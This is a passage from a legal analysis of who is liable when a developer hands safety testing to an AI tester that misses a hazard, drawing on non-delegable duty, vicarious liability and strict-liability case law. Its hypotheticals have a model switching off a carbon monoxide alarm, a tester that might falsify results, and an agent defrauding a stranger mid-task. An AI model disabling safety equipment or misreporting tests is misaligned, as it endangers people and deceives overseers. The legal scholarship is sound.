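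Both judges also denied that the duty would be a great new burden on schools. Until recently, schools' own staff had done most of this work, and the schools were vicariously liable for them. Outsourcing the work had left pupils without a claim. This part of *Woodland* is the closest to AI development, because a developer that replaces its test engineers with Model T also removes people for whom it was vicariously liable.

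Sumption took much of his reasoning from Australia, especially *Kondis v State Transport Authority* (1984). A metal rod fell on a railway worker beneath a crane that his employer had hired, along with its operator, from another firm. The employer was liable for the operator's carelessness because its duty to provide a safe system of work was non-delegable. Justice Mason explained that such duties arise when someone has "undertaken the care, supervision or control" of another person or their property, or is in a position where they assume a particular responsibility for their safety. The other person must also be reasonably entitled to expect due care.

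That test has helped strangers much less. In 2001 Leslie Montgomery was walking along a Sydney footpath when he stepped on some carpet and fell into a pit. A contractor repaving the footpath for the local council had laid the carpet over a broken cover. Montgomery settled with the contractor for $50,000 and won a much larger sum from the council, but the High Court of Australia overturned that award. The council owed pedestrians ordinary reasonable care, which might include supervising the contractor, but it did not have to ensure that the contractor's workers were careful. The court sent the case back to determine whether the council's own officers had been at fault. Australian law does recognise a non-delegable duty to people outside premises where someone carries on a dangerous activity, under *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), but nobody thought that repaving a footpath was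 such an activity.

The most important recent ruling is the High Court of Australia's *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026). A priest, Ronald Pickin, sexually abused the plaintiff, AA, in the late 1960s, when AA was a 13-year-old boy. Priests are not usually employees, and in 2024 the High Court had confined vicarious liability to employment, so AA needed another basis for holding the diocese liable. By five votes to two, the court held that the diocese had owed him a non-delegable duty while he was under a priest's care as a result of the priest's role. It overruled *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003), which had excluded intentional crimes from such duties. The majority reasoned that a delegate who deliberately injures a child has also failed to take reasonable care of that child.

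*High Court Appeal (Judgment)* (Circosta, Gilbert and Nair, 2026) explains that it was enough for AA to show that bishops ought to have known of a general risk that priests might abuse children. AA did not have to show that the diocese knew Pickin was dangerous. By the same reasoning, an organisation that owed a non-delegable duty could not escape it just because its AI delegate had pursued a harmful goal rather than made a mistake. But the organisation would first have to owe the duty, and Foster points out that the court did not decide how far its ruling extends beyond the care of children.

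### A personal duty, or vicarious liability under another name

Most of these judges insist that the liability is personal. In Sumption's account, a vicariously liable defendant has committed no tort and pays for someone else's, while the holder of a non-delegable duty has breached a duty of its own. Foster shows that for a non-delegable duty the court therefore looks at the defendant's relationship with the victim, rather than its relationship with the wrongdoer, where the question for vicarious liability is whether one employed the other.

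Gleeson thought a duty to ensure care was somewhat artificial. "How can a hospital ensure that a surgeon is never careless?" he asked in *Leichhardt*. It can't, so the duty demands the impossible. He suspected that courts were really making some hirers vicariously liable for their contractors. If they said so openly, they would have to explain why those hirers are liable and most others are not, which he expected them to find difficult.

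Sumption's comparison with contracts partly answers the objection that a non-delegable duty is impossible to perform. A company that contracts to do a job carefully normally promises that whoever does the work will be careful. The company cannot control everything a subcontractor does, but the promise still matters because it settles who pays if the subcontractor is careless. A non-delegable duty can work as a guarantee in the same way, though this makes it closer to insurance than to an instruction about how to behave.

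Academics disagree about whether liability for breaching a non-delegable duty is strict. Christian Witting argued that it must be, since a delegate's fault is not the duty-holder's fault. Murphy (2007) replied in *The Liability Bases of Common Law Non-Delegable Duties* that calling a duty non-delegable identifies who owes it, not how demanding it is. He pointed to a case between an employer and a worker, with no contractor involved, in which the judges asked only whether the employer had taken reasonable care. Murphy is right about cases like that, but Rath had taken reasonable care and was still liable, so Witting better describes what happens to a careful defendant whose contractor is careless.

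Whether a claim is for breach of a non-delegable duty or for vicarious liability can affect the damages. AA's damages fell from $636,480 to $335,960 because statutory limits applied to a claim for breach of a non-delegable duty. Circosta and colleagues think those limits would not have applied to vicarious liability, though Foster notes that one of the judges doubted this.

The theory could matter even more when the delegate is an AI system. Vicarious liability requires a tort by somebody else, and software cannot commit one because it owes no duties. A personal duty might avoid that problem. Sumption quotes Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who said in an earlier House of Lords judgment that a hospital could be liable for a staff member's negligent act whether or not that person had breached any duty of their own to the patient. The court would still have to find that the AI system did the job carelessly,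 and how it could judge that is a separate problem. The *Restatement (Third)* makes the visitor's case harder because it treats the American exceptions as vicarious liability, which depends on wrongdoing by the contractor.

### Why these duties and not others

Critics have complained since at least 1956 that courts choose the categories without a principle. That year Glanville Williams, a leading English scholar of tort, argued that the decisions had "no rational grounds" and depended on whether a judge found the language of non-delegable duty attractive. In *Leichhardt*, Justice Kirby collected later descriptions of the field, including "mess" and "inexplicable rag-bag of cases". Even Sumption concedes that English law has no single theory of when or why these duties arise.

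He still thought Williams had been unfair, because in the employment, hospital and school cases the defendant had taken charge of someone who could not easily protect themselves, and the judges' reasons were clear enough from the facts. This is a reasonable defence of those cases, but it does not explain Rath's liability to a stranger in another car. Witting proposed that the duties exist mainly to protect people from bodily injury, which would cover both the pupil and the motorist. Murphy answered with cases about property. In *Bower v Peate* the damage was to a neighbour's house, and in another case a thief took a customer's mink stole.

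Williams also argued, on policy grounds, that liability should rest with the person at fault, that contractors were often far richer than the people who hired them, and that an occasional insolvent contractor did not justify such complicated rules. Hale replied that this argument hardly fits a world in which large organisations outsource their responsibilities to much poorer firms with little or no insurance. An AI delegate has no money at all, which makes it the extreme case of the contractor Hale described.

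Traynor's reasons in *Maloney* come closest to a general principle, but they are too broad. Nearly every hirer benefits from the work, chooses the contractor and can buy insurance. If those facts were sufficient, the general rule protecting hirers would disappear. Rath's case was different because careless brake maintenance can kill people and the legislature had told car owners to keep their brakes in order. A court would probably need something equally specific to impose a similar duty on AI developers.

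### Whether a developer owes such a duty to a bystander

The visitor poisoned by carbon monoxide would probably fail Sumption's test. The visitor had no say in how the developer tested Model B, and the failure was in the testing itself. But the visitor was never in the developer's custody or care, and the developer never took on a duty to protect the visitor in particular. The seriousness of the danger would not change this, since Sumption rejected the idea that a duty could be non-delegable simply because of how risky the activity is.

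*Woodland* fits some deployers better. A hospital that lets Model B adjust its patients' medication has already accepted those patients into its care, and a school that uses Model B to watch a swimming pool has done the same with its pupils. A developer would be in a similar position only if it ran such a service itself, for example by monitoring the residents of a care home.

*Maloney* helps the visitor more, because Maloney was a stranger to Rath and had not entrusted herself to anyone. Most of Traynor's reasons also apply to the developer, which benefits from releasing Model B, chose Model T to do the testing, and can insure against mistakes. Unlike Rath, who could demand reimbursement from Evanchik, the developer cannot demand it from Model T. But Traynor's main purpose was to give the victim a defendant with money, and the developer is the only possible one on its side of the case.

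The developer has a serious argument that the property company is in Rath's position, since Rath owned and operated the car that hit Maloney and the property company operated Model B. The developer would then be closer to the mechanic, who is liable only for his own carelessness. The visitor may have a good claim against the property company. Traynor listed landowners' duty to keep their property reasonably safe among California's non-delegable duties, so the company could not defend itself by blaming a contractor who looked after the alarm. It is less clear that buying access to a model counts as hiring a contractor.

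Section 423 raises a similar difficulty. It applies to someone whose activity threatens death or serious injury unless the equipment is carefully made or maintained. Releasing a model that controls boilers and alarms could qualify, but releasing one that drafts emails would not, and many developers release one general model for both uses. Traynor did not have to assess the danger of cars from scratch, because he could treat the Vehicle Code as the legislature's recognition of it. A court would have a stronger basis for imposing the duty on an AI developer if a legislature had similarly recognized the danger of the kind of system involved.

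### A safety statute that gives victims no right to sue

Section 424 could make a developer liable even if its work is not found to be unusually dangerous. It applies when a statute or regulation requires someone to provide "specified safeguards or precautions" for the safety of others. If that person hires a contractor who fails to provide them, the person is liable to those the rule was meant to protect.

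Suppose a state statute requires developers to test every model, before release, for a tendency to switch off safety equipment. The statute leaves enforcement to the attorney general and does not mention private lawsuits. The developer gives the testing to Model T, which never tests Model B with an alarm, and the visitor sues.

The claim should not fail just because the statute doesn't say whether injured people can sue. Maloney sued in negligence, not under the Vehicle Code. Negligence law already gave her a right to compensation, and the court used the Code to decide what Rath had to do and whether she could pass on the responsibility. The visitor could use the testing law in the same way. England and Australia also have a separate tort of breach of statutory duty, but it is available only if the legislature meant to let injured people sue, so a statute that doesn't mention such suits would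 be a bigger obstacle to a claim in that tort.

Without section 424, the developer's breach of the testing law might raise a presumption of negligence, as the brake failure did for Rath. The developer could then rebut the presumption by showing that Model T had an excellent record and that its own staff had supervised the tests properly. If § 424 applied, that evidence would be no defence to carelessness in the testing, but the visitor would first have to persuade the court to treat Model T like a contractor. California has allowed hirers to delegate some regulatory duties, as in the airport conveyor case, but only where the injured person worked for the contractor.

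Much would depend on the law's wording and purpose. A requirement to run a particular test is a specified safeguard, but a requirement to publish a safety plan probably is not, because a developer can publish the plan on time and then test badly. In *Harris v. Irish Truck Lines*, a 1974 brake case, the Supreme Court of California said the presumption of negligence applies when a statute was designed to prevent the injury in question and to protect people like the claimant. Section 424 also protects only the people the rule was meant to protect. If a legislature wrote an AI law to prevent disasters that kill many people, the developer could argue that the law was not meant to prevent one poisoning in an apartment block.

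An express ban on private lawsuits would hurt the visitor's case more than a statute that is silent about them. If the ban covers only claims brought under the statute, the visitor could argue that an ordinary negligence claim survives and that § 424 still applies to it. If the legislature has also said that nobody may use a breach to establish civil liability, a court would find it hard to accept that argument. Gleeson treated the question in *Leichhardt* as one of statutory construction, and doubted that a legislature would impose a duty to ensure other people's care without making that clear. An American court that follows *Maloney* would probably be more willing to infer such a duty from a silent statute.

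## Whether an AI system can take the place of an employee or contractor

Section 424 makes a hirer liable for a contractor's failures, so a court applying it would have to decide whether Model T, which is software, can stand in for a contractor. A short argument suggests that it cannot, and that the developer therefore remains liable for Model T's work:

1. Liability can pass from one party to another only if the other party is able to bear it.
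2. An AI system has no legal personality, no assets and no insurance.
3. So liability for an AI system's work stays with people and companies.

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, and so to sue and be sued. Humans and companies have it, and AI systems do not. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even when the law protects animals, it does so by imposing duties on humans.

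A legislature could change this, since the law has long granted legal personality to nonhuman things. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, whose examples include corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Rajagopalan argues that these arrangements worked because the entity had human officeholders who acted for it and could be found, questioned and replaced under the law. An AI agent may have nobody in that role. If a legislature made Model T a legal person and did nothing else, the poisoned visitor could sue it but would collect no money.

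A developer could get much the same result today by setting up a small company, licensing Model T to it and hiring it to test Model B. The company would be a legal person and a genuine contractor, so the visitor could no longer rely on the second premise, and § 409 would apply directly. Courts sometimes disregard a company that exists only to avoid liability, but reluctantly.

The first premise has a different weakness, because "able to bear it" could mean either able to pay or legally capable of owing a duty. The premise is false under the first meaning, since the hirer in *Biffa* escaped liability even though the welders' employer was insolvent. It is true under the second, but then the argument proves only that Model T is not liable.

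### Why the developer may not be liable either

The conclusion that the developer is liable depends on someone having to be liable, and tort law has no such rule. When a tree that looked healthy to an expert falls on a passer-by, the landowner has done nothing wrong and the passer-by bears the loss. The developer can likewise say that it chose and supervised Model T with care, but the tests still left out alarms. It can then deny that it was ever liable, without having to claim that its liability passed to Model T.

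An earlier article, *Machines Without Principals*, argues that any person or company with a role in developing a machine is "potentially responsible" for its wrongful acts, because machines lack legal personality. The responsibility is only potential because the claimant still has to show what that person or company did wrong. In the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, legal experts discussing AI agents that break into other companies' systems expect most civil claims to depend on negligence. Claimants would then have to prove that the AI company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm.

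Replacing an engineer with Model T can therefore remove the developer's vicarious liability. If an engineer carelessly left alarms out of the tests, the developer would be liable for the engineer's tort, but if Model T leaves them out, no employee has committed a tort.

A non-delegable duty would fill this gap. If the testing was careless, the developer itself would be in breach, so it would not matter that Model T has no legal personality or money. The visitor would still have to persuade a court to recognise such a duty towards a stranger, and *Maloney* supports that better than *Woodland* does. The court would also need a way to decide whether testing by a machine was careless.

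### Three ways to classify Model T

A court could treat Model T as a tool, an employee or a contractor, and the choice matters most to a developer that has been careful.

| If Model T counts as | What the visitor must prove | Result if the developer chose and supervised it well |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The developer was careless in choosing, checking or using it | Probably not liable |
| An employee | Model T tested carelessly in the course of its work | Liable |
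| A contractor | The developer chose or supervised it carelessly, or an exception to § 409 applies | Not liable, unless an exception such as a non-delegable duty applies |

The contractor label fits Model T poorly, though it would benefit the developer. Kennard's reasons for protecting hirers depend on the contractor running its own business and buying its own insurance. Model T does neither, and the developer can rewrite its instructions or retrain it at any time.

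Yao compares some AI agents to contractors. When a person sets the goal and the agent controls how to reach it, the arrangement resembles the usual test for an independent contractor. If the agent changes its goals without checking with anyone, Yao calls this "autonomous drift" and compares it to an employee's frolic, a departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. A single episode can pass through more than one of these stages, so Yao would have courts use the agent's logs to find where it left the authorised task.

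This scheme is meant to divide responsibility between a user and a separate developer. It suits someone like Sebastian Heyneman, who could tell his agent to look for a speaking slot in Davos but presumably could not retrain it. The company that uses Model T also built it, so there is no separate developer to share the responsibility. Because the company can change how Model T works, it is also more natural to compare Model T to an employee than to a contractor.

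Calling Model T a tool helps the visitor in one respect, because it means that the developer tested Model B and cannot say that somebody else did. But people who use tools are liable only if they use them carelessly. A surveyor who relies on a well-maintained instrument with a hidden fault has probably not been careless.

The surveyor's client might be able to sue the instrument's manufacturer under products liability law, which makes sellers liable for defective products. But the developer never sold Model T. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case, in which a company uses an internal model to watch for misuse of its public models, and thinks it would be "strained" to treat the internal model as part of a product the company has sold if it is separate enough from the public models. The visitor may still be able to claim that Model B, which the developer did sell, was defective.

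### How courts have classified AI so far

The clearest judicial statement comes from Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for users. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and won an order restricting the assistant. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set that order aside. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court held the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user, not Perplexity, was therefore accessing Amazon's computers.

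This was not obvious from the facts. According to the court's description, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reproduces, the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. At the hearing, one judge suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to go in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Another judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

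The decision is a weak guide to tort law. The statute can also lead to criminal charges, and the court worried that Amazon's reading would expose ordinary users to them. The court also declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims". In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman predicts that courts will look more closely at what AI providers do to help their users. A provider that does enough may become the legally relevant actor, though nobody yet knows how much is enough. With Model T the developer is both provider and user, so the developer carried out the tests whichever of the two the law treats as the actor.

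*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) is the broadest survey of how American federal courts handle AI. They sorted 559 opinions from 2006 to 2026 by type of dispute, technology and litigant. The largest group, 217 opinions, concerned the use of AI in litigation itself, such as filing documents written by a chatbot. Another 135 were about intellectual property, and only 38 were mainly about torts or similar harms. Yu and Hutson did not record whether judges treated AI as a tool, an employee or a contractor, so these counts cannot show which view is most common.

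Two of the 38 cases involve safety. In one, the plaintiffs alleged that the railway company Norfolk Southern had relied on automated assessments of its tracks instead of physical protections such as fencing. In the other, a machine-learning model at Uber had flagged a ride as high-risk for sexual assault. The complaint was that Uber neither changed the driver nor warned the passenger, who was then assaulted. Both claims are about what the company did, and neither depends on treating the software as a worker.

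Yu and Hutson, like Chelle and Ahmad (2026) in *AI Regulation Report*, conclude that courts mostly apply existing law to AI. But the survey leaves out state courts, which make most American tort law, and it may miss opinions that refer only to an "algorithm". The researchers also used GPT-5 to label most of the opinions, though they checked samples by hand.

Courts can often avoid classifying an AI system. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death case over a 14-year-old's use of a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida allowed several claims to proceed because of allegations about the product's design, the foreseeability of the harm and each defendant's role. As Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, the judge did not have to decide whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person. A Canadian tribunal did address the chatbot's status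 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, and it rejected the airline's claim that its chatbot was a separate entity. Neither decision settles whether a developer is liable after it has relied carefully on an AI tester.

### Making the developer answer as an employer would

Several scholars would hold companies liable for AI systems roughly as employers are liable for their staff. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that whoever entrusts risky work to an AI system should pay if it causes harm. That person can buy insurance, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to choose, train and monitor the system well. Employer liability also protects victims when the worker who hurt them has no money, and Lior describes AI systems as "inherently insolvent".

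She would place liability on whoever was best able to influence the system by supervising and guiding it. Early in a system's development this will often be the company that designed or trained it, and later it may be the operator. If several parties shared control, they would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could recover the whole loss from any of them. Under this approach, only the developer would be liable for Model T. The developer and the property company might both be liable for Model B, so the visitor could choose to sue the richer one.

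Diamantis has also proposed a labour model of corporate liability for AI, in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar result without treating the system as a worker. They want courts to attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it, using existing rules such as those on employer liability and corporate attribution. They write that "the AI is the means of attribution, not its target" (quoted by Lee and colleagues), and they consider legal personality for AI "a blunt instrument".

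Attribution would help the visitor establish that the developer ran a set of tests that omitted the alarm, but not that running those tests was careless. Gervais and Nay offer five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, including how far it went beyond its instructions and how persistently it pursued its goal. These factors would help if Model T had hidden a fault on purpose, but they are less useful when it simply left out a test.

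Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that because AI programs lack human intentions, a company might escape liability that depends on intention by using a program in place of a person. They propose objective standards, which measure conduct against what is reasonable, whatever anyone's state of mind. Ramakrishnan thinks the worry is unfounded, because an AI agent that pursues ends in service of its goals has intentions in the sense that matters, whether or not it is conscious. The visitor's case does not depend on who is right, since negligence does not require intention.

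It matters more whose conduct the court measures. Ayres and Balkin want the law to concentrate on the people and companies behind AI. In copyright, for example, they would treat an AI company's practices as lawful if it had made enough effort to reduce the risk of infringement. A developer with a good system for choosing and supervising its testers would welcome a similar rule in tort. An objective standard closes the gap only if the court applies it to the testing itself as well as to the developer's management of it.

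The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, does not currently cover AI systems. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes a definition of an agent as a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot give that agreement. Kolt still finds agency law useful for identifying problems. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user will want to know which methods the agent may use, when it must ask permission, and whether it can pass work to other agents. Model A's developer has to answer similar questions when it provides a goal and a computing budget.

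Kolt also warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling agents, may work poorly on systems that act very quickly and for reasons people cannot interpret. Fear of losing a job may make an employee more careful, but liability can affect Model T's behaviour only by giving the developer a reason to train and supervise it better. This supports making the developer pay damages, but it also shows why it is odd to say Model T is at fault.

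### What it would mean for Model T to be careless

Employer liability and a non-delegable duty both require a finding that the testing was careless. One way to show this is to compare Model T with a competent human tester. An expert witness could explain whether an experienced engineer would have tested a building-control model with an alarm, and a jury could understand the answer. But Diamantis (2025) objects in *Reasonable AI* that human performance is too low a standard, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. The comparison is also awkward when the AI and the human have different strengths. Model T might run ten million tests, far more than any team of engineers could, and still miss the one that an experienced engineer would have tried first.

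Comparing Model T with other AI systems avoids that mismatch, but Diamantis points out that there are often too few similar systems to set a meaningful standard. Developers also keep many internal systems secret, so a claimant might not find out what a rival's tester would have caught.

Diamantis proposes a statistical test that combines the two. An AI system would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than the average across all humans and AI systems doing the same activity. Suppose human drivers cover 90 million miles and have 180 accidents, while self-driving cars cover 10 million miles and have 10. The combined rate is 190 accidents in 100 million miles, or 1.9 per million. A new self-driving system with 1.5 accidents per million miles would pass. If self-driving cars later covered 90 million of the 100 million miles, and neither group's accident rate changed, the combined rate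 would fall to 1.1 and the same system would fail. The standard therefore becomes more demanding as better systems spread, which Diamantis sees as an advantage.

This works well for deciding whether a type of car belongs on the road, because cars drive many miles and their accidents are easy to count. It works less well for deciding whether one piece of work was careless, since a surgeon with an excellent record can still be negligent in a particular operation. If the court looked only at Model T's overall rate, a good record would excuse the missing alarm test, however obvious and cheap that test was. Accidents are also harder to count here, because a developer releases few models and a bad test injures nobody until someone uses a model that passed it.

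Ramakrishnan has two further objections to statistical standards. One is that they can become circular. Suppose nearly all competent doctors use the same AI model to diagnose an illness, and the model makes a mistake that injures a patient. A court that compares the model's error rate with that of competent doctors is comparing the model mostly with itself, so the model can never be negligent.

A general-purpose model may also have no suitable comparison group. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs a smart home and malfunctions, burning the house down. No group of human workers does that job. The court could compare the assistant with other AI systems, but it would have to decide whether that meant systems with the same architecture, the same computing power or the same tasks. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to choose. A more basic difficulty is that a model may produce an answer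 without any reasoning that people can follow, so it is unclear what it would mean for the model to fail to take care.

### Whether the same objections defeat a non-delegable duty

Ramakrishnan makes these objections to vicarious liability for AI systems, not to non-delegable duties. But the two are similar enough that a developer would probably raise the same objections to both, along with two others of Ramakrishnan's, about the scope of an AI system's work and the incentives that liability creates.

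An employer is not liable when an employee pursues an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve the employer. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI agent sent online to buy party supplies starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds them. Holding the user or developer vicariously liable would stretch the doctrine a long way. Lior takes the opposite view, that AI systems "have no frolics to engage in" because they exist only to serve the purposes their makers gave them, even when they do so badly. That view is hard to reconcile with agents that form their own intermediate goals, and it would make companies liable for more of their software's conduct than of their employees' conduct.

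This dispute has little effect on a non-delegable duty to test, which covers anything done as part of the testing. If Model T deliberately falsified the results of its tests on Model B, the developer would still be in breach on the reasoning in *AA*. The duty would not cover a fraud that Model T committed against a stranger while it was supposed to be testing Model B.

A related objection, made by Ramakrishnan, is that a model no longer acts for the developer once someone downloads it and runs it on their own computer, just as a charity that trains a young person for work is not liable for what that person does in a later job. This is a serious problem for holding developers vicariously liable for released models. But a careless test takes place before release, while Model T is still working for the developer, so it does not matter who controls Model B afterwards.

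Ramakrishnan's objections about incentives arise because vicarious liability focuses on the model's conduct rather than the developer's. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the model made the answer up, a court might call it negligent. If it took the answer from a faulty database the developer supplied, the court would have to ask whether the model should have trusted the database. Ramakrishnan thinks it absurd for the developer's liability to depend on this.

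Focusing on the model's conduct could also lead developers to choose worse precautions. A developer might prevent misuse by training a model to refuse suspicious requests or by checking users' identities before giving them access. Identity checks may work better. But if the developer is liable whenever the model behaves carelessly, it has some reason to prefer training, because training makes the model's own conduct look more careful.

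A non-delegable duty mostly avoids these problems because it covers the whole job of testing, whether people, models or databases do each part. If Model T relied on an incomplete list of hazards that an employee had written, the court would not have to ask whether Model T should have trusted the list. The developer would also gain nothing by splitting the work between two models so that neither had the full picture. If the duty covered testing but not, for example, monitoring after release, a developer might still put too little effort into testing and rely on monitoring to catch the problems. A court could reduce this risk by defining the duty more broadly, as a duty to take reasonable care that a model is safe to release.

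The objections about standards of comparison are harder to answer, but they do not apply to every failure. In the Model B case, the visitor can point to a specific omission. The tests did not include an alarm, though Model B was going to control equipment in buildings where people live, alarms are a known hazard there, and adding one would have cost little. A court can call that omission careless without calculating Model T's error rate or finding a comparison group. The standard could become circular again if every developer used similar AI testers that all ignored alarms. But the customs of a trade are only evidence of reasonable care, and a court can find a whole industry careless.

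Suppose, however, that Model T did test Model B with an alarm but misread the result, for no reason that anyone can discover. People sometimes misread results too, and not always negligently. A court might have to ask how often a reasonable tester makes that kind of mistake, which again raises the difficulties of deciding whom to compare Model T with. The visitor could easily lose such a case. The visitor could also easily lose a case over some of Model A's work, if Model A designs training methods that no human has tried and that experts cannot yet assess.

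Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by asking only whether the developer itself behaved reasonably. One advantage is that, when a monitoring failure causes harm, a court could tell which body of law applies without first determining whether a person or a model was at fault. But that distinction could still decide the case for a careful developer, which is liable for an employee's carelessness but may owe nothing for a model's error. Ordinary negligence law therefore leaves careful developers with a legal reason to replace their human monitors with models.

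### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Besides relying on ordinary negligence law, Ramakrishnan proposes a change that would make carelessness easier to prove. A claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would have enough evidence of the developer's carelessness to take the case to a jury. The jury would be allowed, but not required, to find the developer liable without expert testimony about how the model was trained or tested.

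Courts already allow similar inferences under *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". This doctrine lets a claimant rely on the accident as evidence of negligence if such accidents ordinarily happen because somebody in the defendant's position was careless. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian does not have to explain what went wrong inside. Many American states have a comparable rule for malfunctioning products.

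Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction for an AI model. A model could be said to malfunction if it does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or if it violates a clear safety expectation held by its users or other people. Model B would probably meet the second definition, since people expect a heating system to leave the carbon monoxide alarm on. It less clearly meets the first, because it was trying to keep the boiler running and may not have been trying to hurt anyone.

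The proposal would help claimants who cannot find experts. Many of the people who understand frontier models work or have worked for the companies that build them, and Ramakrishnan suspects that many former employees still own shares. Independent testing organisations depend on the same companies for access to their models. A visitor with a modest claim would struggle to find a specialist willing to testify against one of these companies.

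The inference helps with the problem of artificial negligence because it starts with Model B's behaviour, which a jury can judge without a statistical standard for Model T. But it does not solve the problem by itself. The developer can answer with evidence that it chose Model T carefully and supervised it well, and if the jury believes that evidence, the visitor loses. If the duty to test were non-delegable, that evidence would not be enough, and the developer would have to show that the testing itself was reasonable. The inference and a non-delegable duty would work better together than either does alone, though no court has yet combined them for an AI system.

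A developer's best response would be that a model's malfunction is weaker evidence of carelessness than a barrel falling from a warehouse. Careful warehouses rarely drop barrels on people, but nobody knows how to train a model that never does anything dangerous. The developer may well be right that the malfunction doesn't show careless training, but this is a poor excuse for inadequate testing. A developer that knows its models sometimes switch off whatever gets in their way has every reason to check what they do with an alarm.

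## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Most of the claims discussed so far require carelessness by the developer or one of its delegates, but strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities does not. If it applied to training or releasing a frontier model, the poisoned visitor would not have to show that Model T's testing was careless, or explain what carelessness means for software. The developer could not defend itself by showing that it chose and supervised its AI delegates well. But the visitor would first have to persuade a court that AI development is abnormally dangerous, as blasting with dynamite is, and existing law makes that difficult.

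### A flooded coal mine

The category began with an English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which Cairns describes the defendants as mill owners who decided to store water for their mill on nearby land. They hired a contractor to build the reservoir. According to InforMEA's case summary, *John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks v Thomas Fletcher*, the contractor came across several old coal shafts badly filled with debris, ignored them and finished the job. When the reservoir first filled, the water broke through and flooded the neighbouring mine.

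The mill owners had not been careless, and the mine's occupier, Thomas Fletcher, had little hope of making them liable for the contractor's carelessness. According to Paterson's *Rylands v Fletcher into Negligence*, English courts did not yet accept that kind of liability, and the first exception came a decade later in *Bower v Peate*, the case of the undermined house. But Fletcher won, because Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that someone who brings onto their land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed two years later. Lord Cranworth, quoted in e-lawresources' *Rylands v Fletcher*, said the owner was liable "however careful he may have been".

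Lord Cairns limited the rule to a "non-natural use" of land, and judges never settled what that meant. According to Paterson, Australia's highest court complained that earlier decisions had put trees, water, gas, electricity and high explosives both inside and outside the rule.

### Six factors, then two

American courts developed the idea into a general rule about dangerous activities, set out in §§ 519 and 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under § 519, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the harm it causes, even if they took the utmost care. Henson (2024) quotes the official commentary's reason in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*: such an enterprise must "pay its way by compensating for the harm it causes".

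Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a lorry loaded with dynamite runs over a pedestrian and nothing explodes, the pedestrian has to prove negligence.

Section 520 lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

1. whether there is a high risk of some harm to people or property
2. how great the harm is likely to be
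3. whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
4. how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
5. whether the place is inappropriate for it
6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A court does not need to find all six factors, but one alone is not enough. Henson observes that most courts start with the third factor and apply ordinary negligence law if reasonable care could deal with the risk.

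Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* has a shorter test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's location and its value to the community are no longer separate factors. Most courts still use the six factors, according to Henson.

### The leaking tank car

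Posner (1990) applied the six factors to a chemical spill in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company*, an opinion that American law students routinely read. Cyanamid had loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, which is flammable and highly toxic, into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana. In January 1979 the car began to leak in a rail yard in the Chicago suburbs, and about 3,000 residents had to leave their homes. The state ordered the railway that ran the yard to clean up the site. The cleanup cost nearly $1 million, and the railway sued Cyanamid.

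In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*, the trial judge, Moran (1987), held Cyanamid strictly liable. He gave the most weight to the location, because the yard was next to a residential area. He also rejected Cyanamid's argument that shipping acrylonitrile was common because it happened almost every day, reasoning that common usage depends on how many people take part in an activity and that very few ship this chemical by the tank car.

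Posner and his colleagues reversed the decision. Posner reasoned that negligence is the normal rule, and that there is no need to abandon it when people can avoid the accidents by being careful. In his view, somebody's carelessness caused this leak, since the chemical does not eat through steel and the chance of a spill from a well-maintained car is negligible.

Posner contrasted the spill with an 1822 case about a balloonist who landed in a vegetable garden in New York City, where a crowd rushing to help trampled the crop. Ballooning was so primitive that more care would not have prevented such accidents, but strict liability gave balloonists a reason to fly somewhere emptier, or less often. Posner doubted it would help as much on the railways, since their hubs are in cities and a detour would often mean a longer journey on worse track.

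He also had to distinguish a Washington decision that imposed strict liability for transporting petrol. One difference was that the petrol tanker had exploded, which might have destroyed the evidence of negligence, while the leaking car could still be inspected.

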